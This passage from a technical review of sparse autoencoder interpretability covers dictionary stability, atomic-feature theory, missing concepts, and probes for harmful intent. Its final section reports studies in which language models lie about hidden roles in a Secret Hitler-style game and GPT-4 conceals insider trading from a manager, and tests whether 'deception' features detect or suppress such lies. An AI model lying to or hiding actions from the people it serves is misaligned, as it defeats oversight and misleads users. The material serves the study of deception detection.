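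Pooling keeps the ordinary loss and combines several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that recurred most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, it reconstructed activation vectors nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. Its average label score was slightly higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.82, but it did slightly worse on two tests of targeted edits. The main drawback is having to train extra SAEs, although a modest number was enough. Some of the selected features also became less stable during the further training, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction. Selecting by recurrence may also discard features for rare concepts, which recur least often and may be the ones an auditor is looking for.

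*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder. An ordinary encoder computes all feature strengths in one step, and they are often not the best ones for the current dictionary. The paper's method, ConSDL, finds the strengths for each activation vector by repeated optimization and then updates the dictionary. Across two vision models and two language models, the average similarity between matched features was 0.84. This was 17.6% above the average of six types of SAE but only 1.9% above the best of them. ConSDL takes more computing power to train and was tested only on small models.

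On their artificial data, agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with how well a dictionary recovered the true directions, across all the methods and settings they tried. This supports using agreement as a rough guide to correctness. ConSDL recovered the true directions almost perfectly, and its runs agreed almost perfectly with one another. Its runs agreed less on real models, and Choi and colleagues suggest that real activation vectors may contain more concepts, more rare concepts, and some concepts that do not correspond to single directions.

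## Features that persist in dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 units

Width, sparsity and seed all change a dictionary, but they may leave part of it intact. Peng and colleagues make the strongest recent case for this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a language model has a fixed set of basic units, which they call atomic features, or atoms. The name helps distinguish these units from the features an SAE learns. From this assumption, they predict what dictionaries of different sizes should have in common, then test the prediction on dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features.

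### The postulate and the uniqueness theorem

The theory rests on one postulate, a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis:

f(x) = A z(x)

Here f(x) is the vector that the model computes for a text x. The matrix A has M columns, one direction of length 1 for each atom, and z(x) lists how strongly each atom is present. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are nonzero on any text. Since M can far exceed the number of entries in f(x), different codes could in principle produce the same vector. To exclude this, the postulate also requires a constant γ > 0 such that

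‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries. If two different codes with K atoms each gave the same vector, their difference would have at most 2K nonzero entries, and A would turn it into zero, which the condition forbids.

A different dictionary might still describe the same vectors. Suppose that a rival dictionary B has M′ directions, meets the same kind of condition, and rebuilds every f(x) exactly with at most K′ directions at a time. Peng and colleagues prove that K′ can't be smaller than K. If M′ = M and K′ = K, then B is just A with its columns in another order. If B has even one direction fewer than A, it needs at least twice as many features on some text:

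M′ < M implies K′ ≥ 2K

They illustrate the reason with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk from their window every day. This person could invent the word "sidewalktree" and describe the usual view in one word instead of two. But a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". The vocabulary would be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and some descriptions would be longer.

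The proof links each atom to the directions of B that rebuild it. If K′ is less than 2K, one can always assign every atom a direction of its own, so B must have at least M directions. AI proved the final versions of the theorems, after the researchers had proved restricted ones, and the proofs have passed a check in the proof language Lean. For almost every choice of atomic directions in d dimensions, a further theorem gives a much higher price for a smaller dictionary:

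K′ ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

With d = 3,072, leaving out a tenth of the directions means using more than 300 at a time on some text.

The uniqueness theorem also requires a condition called richness. Every set of K atoms must occur together, and their strengths must vary enough that the codes don't fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. The coloured shapes of Leask and colleagues violate this condition. "Blue" and "square" always have strength 1 in that example, so all blue squares lie on a single line and one combined feature can reconstruct them. If the two strengths varied independently, blue squares would spread over a plane, and a single "blue square" direction could not reconstruct them. The theorem therefore rules out merged features only where concepts vary independently. Natural text is unlikely to meet the condition in full, since most sets of a few dozen concepts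 never occur together.

### Common atoms first

Real SAEs rebuild activation vectors only approximately, and they may have far fewer features than the model has atoms. A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let p_i be the share of texts that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary with m features recovers atom i if

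p_i ≥ C · T(m)

Recovery means that some feature has nearly the same direction as the atom and fires on nearly the same texts. The constant C doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms pass the test, starting with the most common. Atoms recovered by a smaller dictionary are also recovered by wider ones.

The principle assumes that every text contains exactly K atoms, that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, and that strengths vary over their whole range. The SAE must also be allowed exactly K active features, and its loss must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss.

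Even then, the guarantee is weak. If prevalence falls with the square of an atom's rank, a dictionary four times as wide has only twice as many guaranteed atoms. A bigger problem is the constant C, which has more than 3,000 digits for K = 32 when calculated from the steps of the proof. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for any undersized dictionary in practice. It explains why a stable core could exist and grow, but finding the core's size requires experiments.

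Simulations by Peng and colleagues gave much better results than the guarantee. They trained SAEs on artificial vectors with eight active atoms each. With the right sparsity and a moderately steep fall in prevalence, 92% to 99% of features had a match in every larger dictionary, based on when the features fired. Setting the sparsity far too low reduced these matches more than it reduced matches between directions.

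### Tests on two embedding models

The theory leads to three predictions. Many features of a small dictionary should have matches in all larger ones, dictionaries trained on different text should share features for the atoms common in both, and large enough dictionaries should contain both general features and their subtypes.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which lets a computer compare texts by their vectors. They trained TopK SAEs of nine widths on the vectors of about 90 million texts, and raised k from 32 in the narrowest dictionaries to 128 in the widest. They matched decoder directions one to one, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7, and called a feature persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary. For Gemini, they also trained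 dictionaries of three widths from a second seed.

| Width | k | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in a second seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

The persistent share of about 70% at 4,096 features is the main result, because each persistent feature needed a match in five larger dictionaries. The share is lower at 32,768 features, even though those features needed matches in only two larger dictionaries. The number of persistent Gemini features still rises with width, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as we would expect if the core grows.

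Agreement between seeds is high in narrow dictionaries and falls to 54% at 32,768 features (last column), which helps to reconcile this core with seed dependence. Paulo and Belrose found a similar figure, 42%, at the same width under a stricter rule. Under the atomic theory, the shared features correspond to common atoms, and the others come from rare atoms, which are too numerous for the dictionary to cover. In line with this, features that fired more often were more likely to persist. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, firing frequency separated persistent features from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92. But a frequent feature also gets more training examples, so this pattern would be likely even if the model had no atoms.

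The result depends partly on sparsity. When the researchers retrained the 4,096-feature dictionaries with k = 128, the persistent share fell to 59% for Gemini and 64% for Nemotron.

For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries with 16,384 features on five collections: the full one, datasets based on Wikipedia, datasets without Wikipedia material, and two random groups of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of features had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of PCA directions had a match, and the median was 1%.

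The comparison suggests that similar text alone doesn't produce the matches, but PCA is a weak baseline because its directions can rotate freely wherever the data vary by similar amounts. The seed results are a more useful baseline. Two runs on the same text still leave 13% of features unmatched at 4,096 features and 46% at 32,768, so new text explains only some of the missing matches. However, some of the pairs share training text, because the full collection contains the other four.

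### How a lost parent feature returns

The third prediction contradicts the usual account of splitting and absorption, in which wider dictionaries lose their general features. Peng and colleagues tested it with three known hierarchies: the first letter and first two letters of words, the continents and countries of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the feature that detected it best on half of the data and measured that feature's F1 score on the other half. At every level of each hierarchy, the average score was highest in one of the two widest dictionaries.

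A general feature can lose coverage in a larger dictionary and regain it in a still larger one, as happened with words starting with "a". In the 512-feature Gemini dictionary, the best "a" feature fired on 88% to 100% of the words in each of four groups, "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". In the 2,048-feature dictionary, it still fired on all the "ah" words, but on only 24% of the "ab" words, 34% of the "ap" words and 39% of the "as" words. Separate features covered those three groups, and each of their decoder directions included some of the general "a" direction, as in feature absorption. In the 131,072-feature dictionary, one "a" feature again fired on 93% to 100% of each group, alongside separate features for the two-letter beginnings.

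The paper explains this with a family of three atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog". If the dictionary has only one feature for this family, that feature mixes all three atoms and fires on every pet. With two features, the best choice is "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", and no feature fires on both animals. The researchers call these mixtures molecules. With three features, each atom can have its own, but the third feature is useful only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary independently. Otherwise, the two molecules already reconstruct every vector perfectly.

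However, k was 32 in the two narrower dictionaries and 128 in the widest. When the researchers used k = 128 at every width, the dip at the middle width disappeared. So the experiment shows that a wide dictionary can contain both a general feature and its subtypes, but not that more width alone would restore a lost general feature. The researchers conclude that too strict a limit on sparsity may be the main cause of splitting.

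Matching features by direction can miss large changes in when they fire, which is what an auditor observes. In the 2,048-feature dictionary, for example, the "a" feature's decoder direction is still about 0.92 times the "a" direction of the widest dictionary, plus small amounts of other directions. The two features match under the 0.7 rule, even though one fires on 24% of "ab" words and the other on 95%. When the researchers matched features by the correlation of their activations instead, the persistent share at 4,096 features was 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

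### Disagreements with earlier results

The theorem behind the third prediction excludes absorption by an assumption about strengths. Let the parent direction p have strength s and the child direction c have strength t. The same vector then has two descriptions:

s·p + t·c = (s − t)·p + t·(p + c)

The right-hand side describes absorption, where the parent feature is inactive whenever s = t. This description fails if the child is ever stronger than the parent, because s − t is then negative and strengths in an SAE can't be negative. Peng and colleagues assume that such cases occur, but whether they do is an empirical question. If a model never encodes "short" more strongly than "starts with S", the theorem doesn't rule out absorption of the "starts with S" feature.

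Whether the parent returns in a wider dictionary also depends on the training loss. Under the L1 penalty that Dorrell analysed, it would not return at any width, because an optimal dictionary contains no such hierarchies. This result doesn't apply to the atomic theory, because its SAEs have a fixed number of active features and no penalty on their strengths. The two analyses agree on which features are stable. In Dorrell's, features are stable if each still covers its full range of strengths when any of the others is off, which resembles the atomic theory's requirement that atoms sometimes occur apart.

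Leask and colleagues wrote features of a wide dictionary, such as "Einstein", as sums of simpler parts like those in a narrow one. In the atomic theory, Peng and colleagues do the opposite and write features of a narrow dictionary as sums of features from the widest. For example, one feature in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary fires both on the word "transform" and on a question about Autobots, the robots of the Transformers films. Its direction is mostly that of a feature for the word itself, plus smaller amounts of features for the Transformers franchise, change in general, electrical transformers and geometric transformations.

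Each decomposition treats one dictionary as basic, and that choice determines which labels refer to units and which to mixtures. Under the atomic theory, the "Einstein" feature is probably a molecule from a dictionary with too few active features. Some evidence suggests that molecules break up when a dictionary has enough capacity. Among the best Gemini features for "a" and the two-letter beginnings that start with it, the median similarity between directions fell from 0.14 at 32,768 features to 0.01 at 131,072, although k also doubled from 64 to 128.

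By the same reasoning, the researchers predict that Anthropic trained its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet with too strong a sparsity penalty. The Golden Gate Bridge feature has neighbours for Alcatraz and the Presidio, also in San Francisco, and the researchers suggest that these directions all contain a shared atom for the area. If so, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which has the best-known label in the field, is a mixture. They have not tested this on Claude.

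So far, all the evidence on real models comes from embedding models. An auditor would more often study the residual stream of a model that writes text, and Peng and colleagues call this the natural next test. Rare concepts would also be the last to get stable features, which is consistent with the low agreement between seeds on those concepts.

The paper includes a preliminary test of whether different models share atoms. About 11,000 of the 131,072 Gemini features, or 8%, had a match among the Nemotron features at a correlation threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the number to 27,000. The matches include features for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs, so at least some specific labels describe patterns found in both models.

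### When a sparse code has only one solution

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would determine its solution, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the features. In classical dictionary learning, identifiability usually requires low coherence, meaning that the dictionary's directions are nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models because the models' concepts are correlated. They advise researchers to present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features".

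High coherence causes trouble even when the dictionary is fixed. Suppose that a dictionary contains e₁ and e₂, which are perpendicular, and also features along e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂. Then

3e₁ + e₂ = 2(e₁ + e₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

Both sides use two features and reconstruct the vector perfectly, but they share no features. An SAE limited to two active features could use either pair, and an auditor would read different labels depending on which pair it used.

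*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a separate theory of atoms, with its own way of measuring the angles between them. It proves that, under strong enough conditions, each activation vector has only one sparse code and single-layer SAEs with threshold activations can reliably identify the atoms.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask only that independent training runs agree. This is a weaker requirement than finding the true properties, but researchers can check it without knowing what those properties are. They prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes under four conditions:

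- Both have a low reconstruction error on almost every input.
- The features active on any two inputs, taken together, are nearly perpendicular.
- Features occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.
- The strengths within each combination vary enough.

The last two conditions resemble the richness condition of the atomic theory. The second is easier to meet than that condition because it covers only combinations that occur in the data.

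The paper also names three obstacles in ordinary SAEs. First, feature strengths can't be negative, so an SAE often learns two opposite directions where one would do, and such a pair has the maximum possible coherence. Second, the training loss doesn't keep features that fire together close to perpendicular. Third, the encoder's single step may be too simple to find the best code, a problem ConSDL also addresses.

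Nelson and colleagues removed these obstacles one after another in SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time. They measured the average similarity of matched directions between runs and the overlap of active features, which is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

| SAE | Squared error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active features |
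|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With a penalty for coherence as well | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With a five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

For the TopK SAE, an overlap of 0.40 means two runs share only about 23 of the 40 features active on a token, so claims about which features fire on an input are much less reproducible than the average similarity of 0.81 suggests. Allowing negative strengths raises the number of shared features to about 31, but a feature that can be positive or negative needs a label for each sign.

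On artificial data with known directions, the full set of changes raised similarity between runs from 0.61 to 0.999. The data included negative strengths, which put the ordinary TopK SAE at a disadvantage. On Pythia, the five-step encoder gave the lowest error but also the least agreement. Nelson and colleagues infer that optimization is the main remaining obstacle for this version, since the encoder can represent good codes but training settles on different ones.

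Even if there is a unique best dictionary, training may not reach it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites Safran and Shamir, who showed in 2018 that training can easily get stuck in poor local minima even in simple two-layer ReLU networks. Dorrell shows that extreme width would remove this obstacle under an L1 penalty. With N activation vectors and at least N(N + 1)/2 features, one can rewrite the problem so that every local minimum is also a global one. For 1,000 activation vectors, that means about 500,000 features.

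## Concepts a model knows but its dictionary lacks

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But when Templeton and colleagues searched its largest dictionary, which had 34 million features, in 2024, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* presents this as evidence that the dictionary is incomplete. An auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model had never heard of a borough because the dictionary had no feature for it.

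### The completeness test

To test a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a label for each feature, and a human rater judged whether any label singled out the concept. A label about physicists of the period, "especially" Feynman, was just specific enough to count, but one with "such as" Feynman was not. A borough could therefore fail the test because its feature ranked sixth, had too broad a label, or existed but did not fire on the prompt. True coverage may be somewhat above 60%.

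The same team then tested how a concept's frequency in text affects whether it gets a feature. They chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in a sample resembling the SAE's training text. Chemical elements that were mentioned often nearly always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. In all three of their dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of features that ever fire. The largest dictionary has about 12 million such features, so its threshold is slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens.

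By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features, roughly 80 times as many. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training text must also grow 80-fold. The computation required grows with the product of dictionary size and text length, so it would be more than 6,000 times as large.

The SAE's training text closely resembled the text used to train Claude 3 Sonnet, so the experiment can't distinguish concepts that were rare in the SAE's training text from concepts that the model represents only weakly. The reconstruction can also contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of New York City, which a dictionary could specify by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with another for places in New York state.

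### A worked example of frequency

Suppose a dictionary has one free feature and two concepts compete for it. Each concept has a direction at right angles to everything the dictionary already covers. One of them occurs on a share p of tokens, with strength a. Without a feature, it adds a² to the loss on each of those tokens. With a feature and an L1 penalty of weight λ, the best strength is a − λ/2, and the loss is λa − λ²/4. The feature therefore lowers the average loss per token by

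p (a − λ/2)²

The free feature does more good on the rarer concept r than on the commoner concept c only if

p_r / p_c > ((a_c − λ/2) / (a_r − λ/2))²

If the two concepts are equally strong, the right-hand side is 1 and the rarer one never gets the feature. If the rarer concept has strength 2, the more common one has strength 1 and λ is 0.2, the right-hand side is about 0.22. When the more common concept occurs 100 times per million tokens, the rarer one must occur at least 23 times to get the feature. A concept weaker than λ/2 never gets a feature, no matter how common it is.

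A concept must be more common to get its own feature if it resembles one already in the dictionary. If its direction has a cosine similarity of s with an existing feature's, that feature can recover a share s² of the concept's squared length. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a dedicated feature adds only the remaining 1 − s². For s = 0.8 that is 0.36, so the concept must be about 2.8 times as common as an equally strong but unrelated one. This may have made the London boroughs less likely to get their own features, since a general London feature could already reconstruct much of what the model encodes about each of them.

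Concepts that don't get their own feature may end up sharing one. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) study SAEs for models that handle both images and text. They prove that when a dictionary has fewer features than there are directions, reconstruction error is lowest when the directions are sorted into groups and each group gets one feature. The proof assumes that all concepts are equally common, so it does not predict which ones will go without their own feature. The calculation above and the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues both favour common concepts.

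### The choice of training text

The relevant frequency is how often a concept occurs in the SAE's training text, so researchers partly decide which concepts get features when they choose that text. Suppose a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens of web text but once in 10,000 tokens of chat. Replacing 1% of the web text with chat makes the concept about eleven times as common. By the 1/N rule, a dictionary with about a tenth as many working features could then include it.

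Refusal is a real example of a concept that a dictionary can miss. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a single direction largely controls whether the model refuses a harmful request. A dictionary trained on chat conversations has a feature close to this direction, but one of the same width trained on web text has no feature as close. Its best candidate seems to respond to harmful subjects in general.

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for each model on about 100 million tokens that the model generated when given only a beginning-of-text marker. They reasoned that outside text can contain material the model never learned to handle, which leads the SAE to learn features that don't reflect the model. They called a feature fake if it fired on more than 10% of random token sequences. In five of seven models, SAEs trained on the model's own text had a smaller share of fake features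 than SAEs trained on web text.

Training on self-generated text had a mixed effect on agreement between seeds. On Pythia 2.8B, two runs shared 29% of their features when trained on self-generated text and 13% to 22% when trained on collections of instructions and answers. In four of five other models, web text produced more agreement than self-generated text, which Cho and colleagues attribute to the greater diversity of web text. They did not test completeness. A concept the model seldom writes about would be rare in its own text, so this method is unlikely to help with the concepts that the 1/N rule excludes.

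### Structure in the reconstruction error

A concept without a feature may still be present in the reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this error in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map to predict the error from the activation vector and tested it on about 97,000 held-out vectors.

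A linear map is informative because it can predict the errors left by missing features that have their own directions, but generally not those left by noise or curved structure. For example, let x = 3u + 2v, where u and v have length 1 and are at right angles, and suppose the dictionary has a feature only for u. The error is then 2v, which equals (v·x)v, a linear function of x.

The maps explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the layer and the dictionary. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. The linear part of the error was smaller in wider dictionaries, as expected if those dictionaries had learned some of the missing features. In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity, however wide the dictionary.

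Engels and colleagues conclude that this nonlinear part probably contains fewer unlearned features than the linear part. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to label. These differences are small, so the two parts may not separate as cleanly as the theory suggests. Using a better encoder barely reduced the nonlinear part.

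Adding either part of the reconstruction error back to the reconstruction improved next-word predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. Wide and narrow dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens, so an auditor who finds a passage that one dictionary reconstructs poorly can't count on a wider one to do better.

Low reconstruction error does not prove that an SAE's dictionary is complete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of four SAE architectures on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

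### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts may have no feature because no single direction corresponds to them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for representations that need at least two dimensions. They call a multi-dimensional representation irreducible if it can't be split into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A representation of a place's latitude and longitude could be split in the first way, and a representation of dog breeds in the second.

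"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" sorted the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters and rebuilt activation vectors using one cluster at a time. In one cluster, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order. Other clusters contained circles for the months and for the years of the 20th century. Many features together covered each circle, but the dictionary had no single feature for the whole circle.

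Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In the early layers, moving the point on the circle to another day, with the rest of the activation set to its average, changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, so having the circle does not mean a model can calculate with it.

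Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, conclude that Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week as seven separate states arranged in a circle. They found little evidence of a continuous quantity, in which Monday evening would lie between Monday and Tuesday. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation vector by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt left it unclear which of two days was meant, the vector mostly moved from one day's position straight towards the centre instead of around the circle.

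This makes the weekdays a milder problem for dictionaries than they first appeared. If there are only seven points, seven features with one active at a time can rebuild all of them exactly. On a continuous circle, the same seven features would lose up to 19% of the squared length, at points midway between two days. The seven labels do leave out the calendar order. How far models rely on that order is disputed, since Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but doesn't use the circle for its calculation.

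Colour and temperature are better candidates for continuous representations. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe two tidy ways an SAE can represent a curved concept. A small fixed group of features can span the whole curve and fire together on every point, or each feature can cover its own stretch. The SAEs they examined mixed the two, with redundant features that each responded to several unrelated stretches. Reading the labels of such features one at a time would not reveal the concept. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the groups of features that jointly represent a concept by looking for features whose firing is strongly linked, either because they tend to fire together or because they tend not to.

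### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested a concept that matters more for safety than boroughs or weekdays, namely whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B has a harmful purpose. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get around a model's refusals), and some harmless ones quoted harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The hardest test used other collections of prompts, with new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions.

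A linear probe on the raw activation vectors reached an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. Classifiers that used about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the probe on new kinds of prompt. The team had expected classifiers with only a few features to do better on new kinds of prompt, since they have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

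The SAEs had been trained on web text formatted as user messages, so the team trained them further on real chat conversations. This closed about half the gap to the probe. Training new SAEs on chat alone worked about as well, and adding the experiment's own prompts to the training text made no significant difference. Rarity in the training text is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Some of the information was in the reconstruction error. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the new kinds of prompt than one trained on the raw vectors, and 0.039 lower after the chat training. On familiar prompts the gap was only about 0.002, so testing only on those would have missed most of the problem.

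Smith and colleagues give several possible reasons for the rest of the gap. The dictionary may lack some of the concepts that make up harmful intent, or have distorted versions of them. Or "harmful intent" may be a human category that the model does not represent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no feature for it.

Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the results are weak evidence about completeness. Even a complete dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better than an ordinary probe, because that depends on whether a few concepts are enough for the task. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, whether the concept is unreal or the SAEs are poor. Both points seem right. The result is good evidence against relying on these dictionaries to detect harmful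 intent, but much weaker evidence about which properties the model has.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also reports that adding SAE-based classifiers to a set of standard ones did not consistently improve results. The Google DeepMind team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority and turn to other work, including comparing models and studying models deliberately built to deceive. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploration, partly because they had helped it find a flaw in its own data. A feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts well, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The company later released Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 3.

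### From a missing feature to a missing property

The more complete a dictionary is for concepts of a given kind, the stronger the evidence from a missing feature that the model lacks the concept. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model represents some property, and suppose the dictionary never has a feature for a property the model lacks. If the dictionary covers 60% of the properties the model has, as with the boroughs, finding no feature lowers that probability to 29%. If it covers 8%, as in the artificial test, the probability falls only to 48%.

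An auditor can estimate the dictionary's coverage by choosing other concepts about as common in the SAE's training text as the one of interest, confirming from the model's answers that it knows them, and counting how many have features. This works less well for a property such as deception, which has no obvious set of related concepts that are equally common and may not correspond to one direction. For such a property, a probe on the raw activation vectors is the better check, although it may succeed even if the model represents the property only as a combination of others.

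## Features labelled "deception" that stay silent while models lie

A dictionary feature can have exactly the label an auditor wants and still fail to fire when the model does what the label describes. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this for deception in *The Secret Agenda*. They induced language models to lie and checked whether features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" fired. They also tried to make a model honest by turning such features down.

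### The Secret Agenda game

DeLeeuw and colleagues based their game on Secret Hitler, a party game in which players with hidden roles try to win elections. The model receives an invented record of five rounds and must give a speech in the sixth. It plays the Fascist Leader, who wins immediately if elected president, and two other players demand to know which party it belongs to. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and a new president can pardon offenders. The model can admit its role and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and possibly win.

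All 38 models lied at least once. So did all six that played a version with snails and slugs in place of political parties. Rates differed, with Grok 3 lying in only 2 of 10 trials, but each model had between 2 and 30 trials, too few to compare rates reliably. The prompt also tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the experiment can't show how often models lie without such pressure. The lies are easy to identify, which makes them suitable for testing a deception feature.

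### Four dormant features and one active one

DeLeeuw and colleagues searched the automatic labels of a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 features for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". Four of the matching features stayed inactive during most of the lies. Two are labelled for deception in general (6442, "deception and manipulation", and 14971, "deception and betrayal"), one for political falsehoods (1741) and one for misinformation in the news (10248). Only feature 5665 ("secrecy in interactions") fired reliably. The pattern was similar on selected examples from an earlier study by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 plays a stock trader who acts on an insider tip and hides this from a manager.

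The dormant features may be working normally, because text that activates a "deception" feature is usually about deception. The speech "I am a Liberal" isn't about deception, and only someone who knows the speaker's role can tell it is a lie. In the stock-trading examples, GPT-4 wrote the lies and Gemma only read them, so even a perfect feature for Gemma's own intention to deceive should have stayed silent. Absorption, or a dictionary that lacks the right feature, could also produce this result.

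Feature 5665 is weak evidence in the other direction. The whole game is about secrets, so a feature for secrecy might fire just as often when the speaker tells the truth. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how often it fires on honest answers. They also give no firing rates for the dormant features, describing them only with words such as "rarely" and "most". They call their results preliminary and warn that the observations may not carry over to other dictionaries.

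### Turning the features down

For the steering experiments, they used Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire, whose interface lets a user set a feature anywhere from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (as strong as possible). They adjusted more than 100 features with labels about deception, identity, scheming and similar topics while the model played the snail version as leader of the slugs. The model kept claiming to be a snail, even with the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at either extreme. The interface does work for simpler concepts. For example, adjusting a feature labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts" could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

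There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but made the text much less coherent. Maximizing "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth. Maximizing "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that resembled public apologies. One of the few features that affected the model's honesty therefore has a label about grammar, so a search for "deception" would miss it.

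A wrong label is only one possible reason for the failures. Several features may contribute to a lie, so the others could still produce it when one is suppressed. DeLeeuw and colleagues also suggest that lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that no intervention can remove it without damaging the model's play.

### The insider-trading comparison

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues used 149 prompts to tempt a Llama 70B model to trade on inside information. They sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found a trade without making it, or refused. They then compared each feature's average activation between trades and refusals, without first selecting features by label. They did this with two Goodfire SAEs, one for an 8B model and one for a 70B model. In both, trades and refusals formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map. They conclude that unlabelled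 activations contain a signal that the labels don't capture.

The comparison tests deception only indirectly, because the groups differ in whether the model traded, and making a trade is not the same as lying about it. In the 8B dictionary, the features that best separated the groups have labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These labels fit the groups well, since one contains trades and the other contains refusals. Separating them does not require a feature for deception, and the paper reports no accuracy on new prompts.

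### Where dictionary features do carry the signal

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had better results with Goodfire's features for Llama 3.3 70B. They built a text version of the game Among Us, in which two impostors try to kill five crewmates without being found out. They chose features using a separate set of questions and answers in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest, keeping those that differed most between the two conditions. They then measured how well each feature separated impostors from crewmates.

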